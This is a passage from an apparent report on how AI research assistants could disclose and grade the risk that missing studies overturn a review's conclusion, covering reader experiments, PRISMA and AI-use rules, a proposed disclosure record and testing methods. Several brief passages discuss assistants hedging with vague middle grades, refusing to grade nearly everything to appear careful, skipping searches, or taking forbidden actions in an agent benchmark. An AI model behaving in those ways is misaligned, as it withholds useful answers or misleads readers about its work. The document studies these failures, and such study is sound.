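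This doesn't show that a grade would fail, because the caveat didn't indicate whether the unpublished studies could overturn the result, and it came after the result, when readers had probably formed a view. Büchter and colleagues suggest that a statement about the evidence might work better at the start. If anything, the finding is a reason not to name a gap without explaining its consequences. Schneider and colleagues found that readers did respond to a one-word verdict, which is some reason to prefer a grade to a bare caveat, although the two experiments differed too much to compare directly.

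A grade still has to be in words that readers understand. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) reports parallel trials in the United States and Norway, with 995 people in the analysis. Participants read summaries of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. The summaries described the overall uncertainty in GRADE's standard wording, in plain language, or not explicitly.

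Among Americans who saw no margin of error, 21% correctly understood how uncertain the benefit was when given no explicit wording about it, 33% when given GRADE wording and 37% when given plain language. The Norwegian figures were 42%, 42% and 53%. Plain language also roughly doubled the odds that readers recognised that too little was known (odds ratio 2.05, interval 1.17 to 3.57). The result for GRADE wording was inconclusive (1.34, 0.79 to 2.28), so the trials don't establish that it is worse than plain language. Even with plain language, about half of Norwegian readers and most American readers misunderstood how uncertain the benefit was. Readers are unlikely to understand a label such as "some concerns" any better without an explanation.

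### Words, numbers and false precision

An assistant that puts the risk at 36% appears to know it more precisely than it does. In the earlier example with two unreported trials, the risk ranged from 8% to 76% depending on the results assumed for them, and a single figure doesn't show this range.

The obvious remedy is to give a range and state the assumptions behind it. Experiments suggest that giving a range reduces trust only slightly, though developers may worry that it will make people distrust the whole answer. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments in which 4,249 participants read short texts about figures such as unemployment and migration. Adding a numerical range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations on average, while a sentence saying that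 there was some uncertainty and the figure could be higher or lower reduced it by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced the figure.

In a fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a real article. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem more uncertain without significantly reducing trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a later pair of studies, also found that a general statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the information more than a range did. The paper advises against replacing ranges with such statements.

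Weak evidence deserves less trust, so keeping trust high isn't always the right aim. Readers also need to notice how much uncertainty there is, but they may not. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure without significantly changing how uncertain readers thought the figure was. If people read risks in the same way, "30% to 40%" and "8% to 76%" could have much the same effect. A decision threshold might help readers interpret the width of a range, but this is untested. The ranges in these experiments also described uncertainty in a measurement, not the chance that unseen studies would overturn a conclusion.

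Replacing "36%" with "moderate risk" doesn't avoid false precision, because both can rest on the same guess, and the phrase is harder to interpret. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews research in which some people took "possible" to mean close to 0% and others close to 50%. It also cites evidence that language models assign a higher probability to the same phrase when they already believe the statement it describes. An AI assistant could therefore distort another assistant's verbal grade when summarising it.

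Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In a trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm quite sure it's". Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. But chance can't explain the fall to 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The words a developer chooses for a three-level grade will largely determine how readers respond to it.

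### Whether readers hand over their judgement

Critics of grades worry that a reader who sees "low risk" may not look at the list of missing trials, even if they know the field well enough to spot a mistake. The experiments on AI answers are more directly relevant to this worry than those on printed summaries.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. When the answers included no expressions of doubt, participants agreed with 81% of them and got 64% of the questions right. When half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", agreement fell to 75% and accuracy rose to 73%. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. A missing-evidence grade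 would probably use impersonal wording.

Kim and colleagues placed the expressions of doubt at random, so they gave no clue to which answers were wrong. Participants in the "I'm not sure" group were about as accurate when the engine's answer expressed doubt (76%) as when it didn't (74%). They seem to have become warier of the engine in general, which helped because it was wrong so often. Participants with no AI got 74% right. Recovered studies seldom changed statistical significance, so general wariness could lead readers to doubt many sound conclusions. A missing-evidence grade has to make readers warier specifically of the conclusions that missing evidence is more likely to change.

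*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports several experiments in which 301 people estimated the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o were correct. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they gave to possible answers, was a fairly good guide to which answers were correct. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, a model was more confident in the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

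The gap narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the model's internal confidence. People became better at telling which answers to trust, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

Readers of a research answer are in a somewhat better position. Someone who learns that missing evidence could overturn a new drug's apparent benefit can choose an established drug, ask a librarian for the missing papers or wait for a trial to report. Some of these choices require knowing what is missing, so a grade should come with a list of gaps. A model's confidence is no substitute for a grade, because high confidence can be justified for a summary of six trials even when the model has no information about what a seventh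 found.

Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long account of missing evidence could similarly reassure readers by looking thorough, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Villavicencio and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether people defer to AI judgement. They compared AI answers without uncertainty scores to answers with one overall score, a score for each reasoning step, or a score for each word. None of the scores significantly improved accuracy. Participants who saw one overall score agreed with the AI about as often as those who saw no score, but became slightly less confident in their own answers.

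More worryingly, when participants saw a score for each reasoning step, they opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They didn't agree with the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants felt able to judge the answer from the scores and so saw less need to look elsewhere. The format may also have contributed, because the step scores appeared in an interactive diagram and the overall score in a simple bar.

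A missing-evidence grade resembles the overall score more than the step scores, which is mildly reassuring. Grading every gap separately would be closer to the step scores, which discouraged checking. The reasons behind a grade may matter more than the grade itself. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help. It found that the AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and that the effect of that confidence depended substantially on the quality of the AI's explanation.

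Critics should also compare a grade with what readers do now. Readers who would accept an AI report unchecked already rely on the AI's judgement, and a grade at least gives them a warning. Grades mainly harm readers who would otherwise have checked the report.

### When every answer carries the same warning

An assistant has an incentive to choose the middle level, because "some concerns" is almost never clearly wrong, while a "low risk" rating is an obvious mistake if a hidden trial later overturns the conclusion. Human reviewers have a similar incentive, and in the nutrition study the pairs gave the middle rating 39 times out of 84. Developers could discourage this by scoring grades against evidence that turns up later and penalising vague ones. This is easier with probabilities than with labels, because an assistant that habitually answered 50% would score badly if conclusions seldom changed.

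If the drift continues, readers will see the same warning on nearly every answer and may stop noticing it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that people can start to ignore repeated AI disclaimers, and that they may take "this may be inaccurate or incomplete" as a sign of honesty instead of a reason for caution. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested a browser extension that warns chatbot users about risks, cites research showing that people pay less attention to security warnings as they see more of them. It recommends cutting redundant warnings and calls for longer trials to see whether attention lasts. How quickly readers would start to ignore a missing-evidence grade is unknown.

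Assistants could limit fatigue by showing a prominent warning only when the risk is unusually high. Results from Schneider and colleagues suggest that this would lose little, because people responded to no label much as they did to "high quality". But leaving out the warning is safe only if the assistant has checked for missing evidence. Readers would be just as reassured if there was no warning because the assistant never searched a trial register, so the answer should still briefly state whether the assistant searched one.

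### Who answers for the grade

A published review has named authors who can defend or correct its ratings. If an AI assistant issues the grade, the developer can say the user was supposed to check it, the user can say they relied on the grade, and a doctor who acts on the report may assume that someone else looked for missing trials. No experiment seems to have measured how often this happens with AI research assistants.

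Replacing the grade with a general notice that answers may be incomplete would still shift responsibility to the reader, and would give them less information. A grade can make the division of work clearer if the assistant also states which registers it searched, what it assumed about the missing results, and whether a person checked the search or the assumptions. The reader, or an organisation acting for them, should still decide how much risk to accept. These steps don't settle who is legally liable when a grade proves wrong.

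### Gaps and break-even points without a grade

As a middle position between a grade and a bare list, the assistant could name the gaps it knows of and give the break-even point, without stating the chance that the missing trials fall below it. This avoids most of the false precision and suits experts, who can judge that chance themselves.

For other readers, a break-even point in standard deviations is harder to understand than a margin of error. When Holst and colleagues added a margin of error to their summaries, 21% to 36% of readers in each group understood the statistical uncertainty, compared with 4% or fewer without it. The addition helped, but most readers still didn't understand the uncertainty.

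An assistant could give the same information as a grade in plain words. For the example with two unreported trials, it might write: "Two finished trials have not reported their results. If their average benefit was less than a third of the published one, this treatment would provide less benefit than you said you needed." This links the missing evidence to a conclusion, as a grade would, and states the consequence, which the caveat about Oroxil left out. Büchter and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which short explanations of what an uncertainty meant changed people's intention to take a drug by 12 and 19 percentage points. Those explanations concerned indirect measures of benefit and unknown safety, so the effect for missing trials could be smaller.

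On present evidence, the plain sentence is a better default than a grade for known missing studies. It does not depend on an unvalidated probability, and the trials of plain language support it at least indirectly. However, readers must judge for themselves whether "less than a third" is likely, and many will have no basis for doing so. An assistant could give those readers a probability and its assumptions on request, so that people who would rather make their own judgment don't see the probability first.

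The middle position works less well for suspected missing studies, because the assistant can't calculate a break-even point for them. The assistant would have to describe the strength of publication bias instead, and a statement such as "journals would have to favour positive results fivefold" probably means little to a patient.

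## What reporting standards require and what an AI assistant should disclose

Human reviewers already have rules about what a review must report, and an AI assistant could adopt some of them. The main set is PRISMA 2020, the guideline that Cruz and colleagues used to check PARIS. It is designed mainly for reviews of health treatments, but Page, Moher and colleagues (2021), in their guide to *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, say its items also apply to reviews of social or educational programmes. Newer rules cover how reviewers should declare their use of AI. Neither set requires reviewers to state whether missing evidence would change a particular conclusion.

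### What PRISMA 2020 covers

PRISMA requires reviewers to name every database, trial register and website they searched, and to give the date they last searched each one. They must also publish the full search strategy for each, because a reader who sees only one strategy can't spot errors in the others.

The guide's model examples include a review of treatments for overactive bladder, in which the reviewers tested their search on eight studies they already knew to be relevant. The search found all eight, but five of them had supplied the search terms, so the other three, taken from earlier reviews, were the main test. An AI assistant could run a larger version of this check by counting how many of the studies listed in an existing review its own search finds.

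PRISMA also has rules about studies that reviewers leave out. Page, Moher and colleagues advise reviewers not to give "no relevant outcome data" as the reason for excluding a study, because the phrase could mean that the investigators never measured the outcome or that they measured it but didn't report it. The first is usually innocent, but the second may be selective non-reporting. Under item 16b of the *PRISMA checklist*, reviewers cite studies that appear to qualify but that they excluded, and explain why. The standard flow diagram has a box for the number of papers reviewers could not obtain, but no place for the titles. The orthodontic review that named its eight unobtained reports therefore did more than the diagram required.

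Two items deal directly with missing evidence. Under item 14, which covers methods, reviewers describe how they assessed the risk of bias from missing results, how many people did the assessment and whether they worked independently. If they used an automated tool, they also report how it was trained and how well it performs, according to *14. Reporting bias assessment*, a page from the EQUATOR Network, which maintains a library of reporting guidelines. Under item 21, which covers results, reviewers who used a tool such as ROB-ME should present the rating, their answers to the tool's questions and the information behind those answers. The matrix of studies and results is optional.

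EQUATOR Network's *21. Risk of reporting biases in syntheses* includes an example from a review of latrepirdine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Four trials rated patients' overall change on the same scale, but only one, with 183 patients, reported the results. In that trial, patients on latrepirdine improved by 0.60 points more than those on placebo (0.31 to 0.89). The reviewers named the three trials that didn't report these results and declined to draw a conclusion, citing imprecision and reporting bias.

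That disclosure is good and brief, but a break-even point would make it more useful. If each of the three trials that did not report were as large as the one that did, the benefit would stay significant in a simple inverse-variance analysis unless the three had an average benefit of about zero or worse. A reader could then judge whether that was likely. If the three trials were much larger, the overall benefit could lose significance even if they showed a small benefit on average.

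### How much compliance with PRISMA tells a reader

A review can follow PRISMA without having looked for missing evidence, because PRISMA covers what reviewers report, not what they do. *PRISMA 2020 Is a Reporting Guideline for Systematic Reviews* (Østengaard, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) examined how a random sample of 200 reviews that cited PRISMA 2020 had used it, and concluded that reviewers often misuse it as a guide to conducting a review.

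The items are also worded to cover the methods that reviewers used. Page, Moher and colleagues ask reviewers to name any register they searched, but let them decide whether to mention that they searched none. If the methods section names no register, a reader can probably infer that nobody searched one, but has to notice the absence first.

More than half of the meta-analyses that Maier and colleagues checked did not assess publication bias, so many reviews have little to report about it. David Moher, one of PRISMA's developers, noted in slides for a National Academies committee that there is little data on how often review teams search preprints, which are papers posted online before journals have accepted them.

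### Rules on declaring AI use

Four organisations that produce or publish systematic reviews issued a joint position statement on AI (Flemyng et al., 2025). They are Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (mainly social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under the statement, human authors are responsible for a review whatever tools they use. They should declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, and report its name, version, date of use, purpose and limitations. They must also justify its use with evidence that it suits the task.

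The statement also says reviewers should comment on the potential impact of each limitation, which is the closest it comes to requiring them to disclose missing evidence. A reviewer whose AI tool could read only open-access papers would have to declare that limitation and comment on how it might affect the findings, though a general remark would be enough. The statement's examples of AI judgements include deciding whether a study is eligible, rating bias and assessing certainty, but not searching, even though an AI search determines which studies a human gets to judge.

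AI can also reduce missing evidence. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a single person screening abstracts has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, and suggest using AI as a second screener.

The statement supports the aims of RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), three guidance papers for reviewers, developers and organisations. UBC Wiki's *PRISMA-S & AI (Artificial Intelligence)* dates the third version to 13 March 2026. Nested Knowledge, a company that sells AI review software, interprets the 2026 guidance stage by stage in *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*. On its reading, AI search is suitable only for scoping a topic or supplementing a traditional search. Some AI search tools find fewer than half of the studies a traditional search does, and they don't always show where they looked. Reviewers should validate AI screening within their own review.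 They should not use AI to summarise results across studies or have a language model pool numbers itself, but they can use code it writes if they document it.

Taken literally, this excludes most of what an AI research assistant does when asked a question, because the assistant does all the searching and summarises across studies. The guidance may be too strict about synthesis, since systems such as LUMEN already run meta-analyses, but the plume test supports its caution about search. Rules for human reviewers who get some help from AI also don't cover what an assistant should disclose when there is no human reviewer.

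RAISE's framework for deciding whether to use a tool is useful for thinking about grades. Flemyng and Lenkewitz describe it in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, a set of 2026 slides. The possible decisions are to proceed, to proceed with safeguards or not to proceed, and the last applies when nobody has validated the tool for the proposed use. A missing-evidence grade from an AI assistant currently falls into that last category. A list of unopened papers doesn't depend on validation in the same way, because a person can check each item.

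PRISMA has no official extension for reviews that use AI as a tool. *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* (Holst, Moenck and colleagues, December 2025) proposes one called PRISMA-trAIce. The article's text gives the number of items as 14, but its table lists 17. They cover the tool, its prompts and settings, the human checks and the tool's measured performance. One item requires reviewers to distinguish papers excluded by AI from those excluded by people, which would make wrongly rejected studies easier to find. No item requires them to report which studies the AI failed to reach.

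The group that oversees PRISMA refused to endorse the checklist. Moher and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA-trAIce*, object that the Hamburg team did not follow the group's procedures and said little about how it chose the items. They agree that PRISMA needs guidance on AI tools and expect to release their own soon. One of them is Matthew Page, who led the work on ROB-ME, so the official guidance could plausibly connect AI use with missing evidence. A separate project, PRISMA-AI, covers reviews of studies about AI.

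The US National Academies, which advise the government on science and medicine, published standards for systematic reviews in 2011 and have set up a committee to update them. According to the project page for National Academies' *Finding What Works in Health Care*, the committee's tasks include considering the appropriate use and human oversight of AI, and whether the standards suit rapid reviews. In April 2026, Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, recommended that the committee expect reviewers to remain responsible for the review, show that AI won't compromise its rigour, report AI use fully and keep AI under human oversight. These four expectations concern the use of AI, and none requires reviewers to disclose missing studies.

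### The gap between the two sets of rules

The table compares the duties. "AI rules" means the joint statement and PRISMA-trAIce.

| Subject | PRISMA 2020 | AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sources searched | Names, dates and full search strategies | Role of any AI tool in the search |
| Sources that blocked the search | No specific item | At most, a limitation of the tool |
| Papers found but not obtained | The number | No specific item |
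| Registered studies without results | No separate item, but may appear in the bias assessment | No specific item |
| Results missing from included studies | Bias assessment, with an optional matrix | No specific item |
| Effect of missing evidence on a conclusion | Sensitivity analyses, if reviewers ran any | General comment on the impact of the tool's limitations |
| AI tool, version and human checks | Partly, for screening and some other steps | Detailed requirements |

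A reviewer could follow every rule in the table and still leave the reader unable to tell whether 40 unobtained papers matter. That may be tolerable in a published review, where the authors and peer reviewers have had a chance to think about it. With an AI assistant, there may be no one who has thought about it. The rules also apply only to people who write reviews for journals, so they don't cover an assistant's answer to someone's question about a drug.

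Declaring AI use does not make up for this. From "Claude Opus 5 searched the literature on 29 July", a reader learns how the search was done but not whether the model had a library login. In the plume test, the same model found about five times as many articles with a login as without one.

### A proposed disclosure record

The record below is a proposal based on the evidence in the earlier sections. Nobody has tested it on readers or checked that assistants can fill it in reliably. Its nine entries are filled in for the example with two missing trials. The search details, the unopened abstract and the sizes of the individual trials are invented.

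| Entry | What the assistant states | The two-trial example |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | What it searched and when, and which sources blocked it | PubMed, Embase and ClinicalTrials.gov, on 1 December 2026. One publisher's website blocked it. |
| Unopened papers | The title of each, and the study it belongs to | One conference abstract, from a trial already included |
| Registered studies without results | Register number, size and completion date of each | Two completed trials, with 300 and 100 participants. The published trials have 400. |
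| Results missing from included studies | Each relevant outcome that investigators planned but did not report | None found |
| Conclusion and threshold | The claim at stake and the effect size at which the reader would act differently | The benefit is at least 0.20 standard deviations. The published estimate is 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50). |
| Likely direction of distortion | Whether the estimate is probably too high or too low, and why | Probably too high, because sponsors have more reason to withhold disappointing results |
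| Break-even point | What the missing studies would have to show to change the conclusion | An average effect below 0.10, a third of the published one |
| Grade, or refusal to grade | A level of risk with its reason, or the reason for giving none | No grade, because the answer depends on a guess. The risk is 8% if the missing trials match the published ones, 36% if they show half the effect and 76% if they show none. |
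| What would settle it | The evidence most worth obtaining | Results from the trial with 300 participants |

The first four entries are mostly factual, and ordinary software should fill in the counts from the search logs. Every entry needs an answer, because a blank could mean either "none found" or "not checked".

The assistant should group the papers it couldn't open by study, because one trial can produce a protocol, a main article and several follow-up papers. Page, Moher and colleagues distinguish between a study and the reports about it for this reason. Five unopened papers might cover five missing trials or none. The assistant can often still read a paper's abstract. If the abstract gives the result, the assistant should use it and say that it came from the abstract. If the abstract omits the outcome, the assistant shouldn't assume that nobody measured it.

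The assistant should state the conclusion and threshold before anything that depends on them. If the reader hasn't given a threshold, the assistant can propose one and show how the break-even point would change with a different threshold. In the example, a reader who needs a benefit of only 0.15 can keep the conclusion unless the average benefit in the missing trials is below zero.

The assistant should be allowed to answer "unknown" when asked which way missing evidence distorts a conclusion. That will often be the right answer, especially when the missing papers are on a blocked website. The assistant should be tentative even about unreported drug trials, because when Hart and colleagues included recovered data, as many estimates of benefit rose as fell.

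The assistant should name the statistical model and calculate the break-even point with code that readers can inspect. The break-even point covers only studies of known size. For suspected missing studies, the assistant can add how strongly journals would have to favour positive results to change the conclusion (fivefold in this example, under the earlier assumptions).

### When to grade and when to refuse

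When registered trials have not reported, an assistant could call the risk "low" if the chance of a changed conclusion is under 5% even when it expects the missing trials to show no effect. It could call the risk "high" if the chance is over 50% when it expects them to show half the published effect. Otherwise, it would give no grade and report the break-even point and the range of risks.

The cut-offs are judgement calls. Five per cent is close to the base rate suggested earlier for a significant benefit losing its significance, so "low" would mean about the ordinary risk or less. Half the published effect is roughly what the unpublished antipsychotic trials showed, although other treatments may differ. Papers on a blocked website are less likely than unpublished trials to show weaker effects, so assuming they found half the published effect would be a strict enough test for "low".

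In the two-trial example, the claim that the benefit is at least 0.20 gets no grade. The claim that the treatment helps on average gets "low", since the risk is only 2% even if the assistant expects the missing trials to show no effect. Whether the same record reassures a reader therefore depends on which claim they care about. A "high" grade would be rare, because it would need something like the early reboxetine data, where most of the patients known to have been studied were missing.

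This rule has no middle level such as "some concerns", which would be the easiest way for the assistant to avoid a clear answer. A refusal with its reason is more informative than a middle rating, because a reader can see what is unknown and may be able to find it out. The assistant should also refuse when it doesn't know how many studies are missing or how large they are, or when it hasn't searched any register. It should not use the shape of a five-study funnel plot to make up for these gaps.

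An assistant could refuse to grade the risk almost every time and look careful while doing so, and refusals may well be common because most meta-analyses are small. A refusal would still be more informative than a general caveat, since it comes with a list of gaps and, where the sizes are known, a break-even point that someone can check. A more serious problem is that the percentages, and therefore any "low" grade, rest on unvalidated assumptions. The assistant should show the break-even point by default, but keep the grade behind a link or a request until somebody has tested it.

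The last entry matters because readers can sometimes get the missing evidence themselves. In the example, the larger missing trial is more worth pursuing. If it found an effect of 0.20, the smaller one would have to find harm of more than 0.20 to pull the pooled effect below the threshold. If it found no effect, the smaller one would have to find an effect of at least 0.40, more than the published trials found, to keep the pooled effect from falling below the threshold. A reader with time for one email should therefore write to the larger trial's sponsor. For papers the assistant did not open, the reader may need only a library login.

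### Quick answers and full reviews

Most people who ask an assistant a question will not read nine entries, so a quick answer needs one sentence of disclosure next to its conclusion. PRISMA's separate checklist for abstracts is the closest precedent, since some readers never get past the abstract. It requires the date of each search and a brief summary of limitations, but its examples of limitations (bias within studies, inconsistency and imprecision) do not include missing studies.

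The wording depends on what the assistant found.

| Situation | Sentence in a quick answer |
|---|---|
| Known gap that could change the conclusion | "The published benefit is large enough for you, but two finished trials haven't reported, and it would be too small if theirs averaged less than a third of it." |
| Registers checked, conclusion robust | "ClinicalTrials.gov lists no finished trials without results, and the benefit would still be large enough for you if we ignored every trial that found a significant one." |
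| Registers not checked | "This search did not cover trial registers, so finished trials with different results may exist." |

The third sentence is close to a general caveat, and readers may learn to ignore it. But the assistant can correct the failure it describes, usually within minutes, so developers should treat the sentence as a prompt for the assistant to search a register before answering. If the register is down or blocks the assistant, the sentence should name the register.

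A full review needs the whole record. The sources and unopened papers can appear once, but the entries from missing results onwards should appear separately for each main conclusion. The record fits fairly easily into PRISMA, with sources under item 6, unobtained papers with the flow diagram, and missing results, break-even points and grades under item 21. The declaration of AI use stays separate and names whoever checked the record. If the assistant decided borderline cases on a person's instructions, as happened with PARIS, the declaration should state that too.

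Human reviewers could use the same record, since only the blocked websites are specific to AI. Having to write "not checked" beside trial registers might prompt a team to check them.

### Fields without registers

The record works best for drug trials, where a register shows how many trials finished and how large they were. Many fields have no such register. In those fields, the assistant should look for partial substitutes and write "no register covers this field", which is different from finding no missing studies.

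Some substitutes are quite good. Lists of funded projects can serve as small registers. Franco and colleagues, for example, could follow 221 survey experiments because one research programme had accepted them all. Conference programmes, dissertations and plans that researchers posted in advance can also reveal studies that have no journal article. Preprints are especially useful to an AI assistant because many are free to read. According to Moher's slides, about two thirds of preprints later appear in journals. The rest may never appear in one, but their results are available to anyone who searches for them.

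The direction of distortion is harder to predict outside medicine. An assistant can expect effects in a psychology literature to be overstated, but Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found little sign of this in economics. An assistant that assumed overstatement in economics, as it would for drug trials, might correct for a bias that isn't there.

An AI assistant should normally refuse to grade the risk that missing evidence changes a conclusion. The usual break-even point can't be calculated without the sizes of the missing studies. If the question has a numerical answer and enough studies, the assistant can instead report how strong publication bias would have to be to change the conclusion, and whether the conclusion holds in the worst case.

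Other conclusions are about what a literature contains, and these can have a break-even point measured in papers. Suppose an assistant has read 42 of 102 articles on a weather pattern, and 30 of the 42 describe it as mainly a summer event. For most of the 102 to agree, at least 22 of the 60 unread articles would have to describe it that way. If the unread articles resemble the others, about 43 of them will. The claim looks fairly safe, unless the unread articles are older and use a different definition. Counting papers would be a poor way to decide whether a drug works, because it ignores the size of the effects and of the studies.

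That calculation needed a count of the articles that exist, which Al Kalbani and colleagues had only because human reviewers had compiled one. Without a count, the assistant can compare its results with the reference list of an earlier review, much as the bladder reviewers did. If it finds 12 of 20 listed papers, its search probably missed many other papers too, and the record should report "12 of 20" in place of the missing total. Papers in an earlier review are probably easier to find than unlisted ones, so the search could have missed more than 40% of the papers that exist.

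## How the disclosures could be tested

The whole disclosure record needs testing, including the grade. Thomas and Hair, summarising RAISE's guidance on evaluating AI tools, advise testing each part of a multi-stage system separately. That suits the record because an assistant could list every blocked website correctly and still misjudge whether the missing papers matter.

### Scoring a forecast

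A missing-evidence grade is a forecast, so testers can score it once they know whether the conclusion changed. If an assistant is calibrated, about 20% of the conclusions it gives a 20% risk will change. Discrimination is the ability to give higher risks to conclusions that change than to those that don't. The usual measure of discrimination, on which guessing scores 50%, is the probability that a randomly chosen conclusion that changed had a higher stated risk than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half.

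The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = Σ(fᵢ − oᵢ)² ÷ n

Here fᵢ is the stated probability that conclusion i will change, oᵢ is 1 if it changed and 0 if it held, and n is the number of conclusions. A perfect score is zero. Suppose 20 of 100 conclusions change, and one assistant flags 25 of the 100 as risky, including 15 of the 20 that change.

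| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all 100 | No | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% for all 100 | Yes | 50% | 0.16 |
| 90% for the 25, 1% for the other 75 | No | 81% | 0.13 |
| 60% for the 25, about 7% for the other 75 | Yes | 81% | 0.11 |

In the last row, the 25 risky conclusions contribute 15 × 0.4² + 10 × 0.6², or 6.0. The other 75 contribute about 5 × 0.93² + 70 × 0.07², or 4.7. Dividing the total by 100 gives 0.11. The assistant that says 20% every time has the right average, but its forecasts don't distinguish risky conclusions from the others, so they wouldn't help a reader who has two answers and time to check only one.

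An assistant can't improve its expected Brier score, where lower is better, by overstating or understating the risk. If the true chance is 20%, saying 20% scores 0.16 on average, while saying 50% scores 0.25 and saying 0% scores 0.20. But scores from different test sets aren't comparable. If only 5 of 100 conclusions changed, saying 5% every time would score about 0.05, which looks excellent even though the forecast doesn't distinguish the conclusions that changed from those that didn't. Testers should therefore compare each assistant with a constant forecast on the same set. The assistant in the last row scores a third better than that constant forecast.

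Testing verbal levels requires many cases. The rule proposed earlier reserves "low" for risks under 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that conclusions graded "low" change less than 5% of the time requires at least 59 of them, even if none changes.

The test must also count refusals, because an assistant could otherwise grade only the easy cases. Madeyski and colleagues object to a similar practice in tests of screening, where researchers left out the papers a model couldn't classify. They also want testers to publish the full table of decisions against outcomes, which only 7 of the 29 papers they examined did, and to weight the two kinds of error. By default, they count missing a relevant paper as ten times as bad as wrongly keeping an irrelevant one.

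At that ratio, an assistant should warn whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 11. The assistant in the last row would warn about 25 conclusions and incur a penalty of 60 (10 false alarms at 1 each plus 5 missed changes at 10 each). The assistant that always reports 20% would warn about everything and incur a penalty of 80, and one that never warned would incur 200. Warning about everything is therefore not as bad a policy when missed changes are much worse than false alarms, although this calculation ignores warning fatigue.

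### Hiding studies from a finished review

The most practical way to test the grade is to hide some of a completed review's studies, ask the assistant for a conclusion and a grade, and then put the studies back to see whether the conclusion changes. A benchmark such as *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) could supply the questions.

We can try this with the seven coffee trials, counting a conclusion as changed if the interval switches between including and excluding 1. Hiding a single trial changes the conclusion only if that trial is Amore-Coffea. Hiding two trials changes it for 5 of the 21 possible pairs. Most random deletions therefore leave the conclusion unchanged, so testers will need many reviews to find enough changed conclusions.

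Testers should also hide different studies from the same review. Li, Shung and Stadie did this in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026), using medical cases and questions that need facts from three paragraphs. Each time they withheld a different piece of evidence, they sampled ten answers to see how often a model was right. They then compared that rate with the model's confidence before answering. Before training on this task, a model became more confident with every useful paragraph, even if the deciding one was still missing. On one type of question, it was 71% confident with two of the three paragraphs but right 6% of the time. After training on many such combinations, its confidence with two paragraphs fell to 16%.

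Li and colleagues also prove that calibration alone can't catch this failure. They split squared error into two parts, one for how well a model judges each question's average difficulty and one for how well its confidence follows changes in the evidence. A model that always gives a question's average is perfectly calibrated, but the second part of its error can still be large. For the coffee review, that model would put the risk at one in seven whichever trial was missing. A better assistant would notice that without Amore-Coffea the interval starts at 1.08, very close to the line, and raise its estimate of the risk.

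No assistant can know what an unseen trial found, so a perfect score is impossible. A fair baseline is a short program that takes the sizes of the missing trials from a register and does the break-even calculation with a fixed expected average. If a language model can't outperform it, the program should produce the grade.

Testers can hide studies in ways that imitate different causes of missing evidence. Hiding them at random imitates a website that blocks bots for reasons unrelated to the studies' results. To imitate publication bias, testers could hide 60% of the non-significant studies and 10% of the significant ones, though these figures are invented and nobody knows the true ones for most fields. To imitate a missing subscription, they could hide everything from one publisher. They should report the results for each method separately, because an assistant might do well when studies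 are hidden at random but badly when the hiding imitates publication bias.

If later trials cite a hidden study such as Amore-Coffea, an assistant can discover that it exists. This is realistic for a paper behind a paywall but not for an unpublished trial, so testers should remove such mentions only in the second case. Leaving an empty row for the hidden trial would also overstate how well the assistant does in ordinary use. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at noticing text removed from a document but did much better when placeholders marked the gaps.

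Sometimes the assistant could find the missing evidence if it looked. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) removed a document that a question required and gave models a search tool limited to a fixed pool of documents. Two models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, frequently answered without retrieving the document. Testers could build a mock register of trials in the same way and see whether an assistant searches it before grading the risk.

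### Cases where the right grade is low

If every test review is missing something important, an assistant that always warns will score well. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in a test of agents that make payments, share files and carry out similar tasks. It has 300 pairs of tasks with identical requests and tools. In one task of each pair, a fact such as a spending limit makes the action forbidden, and in the other the action is allowed. An agent that refused everything would avoid all the forbidden actions but complete none of the allowed ones. All ten models took fewer forbidden actions when they were given a way to look up omitted facts, but they differed in whether they used it and whether they then acted correctly.

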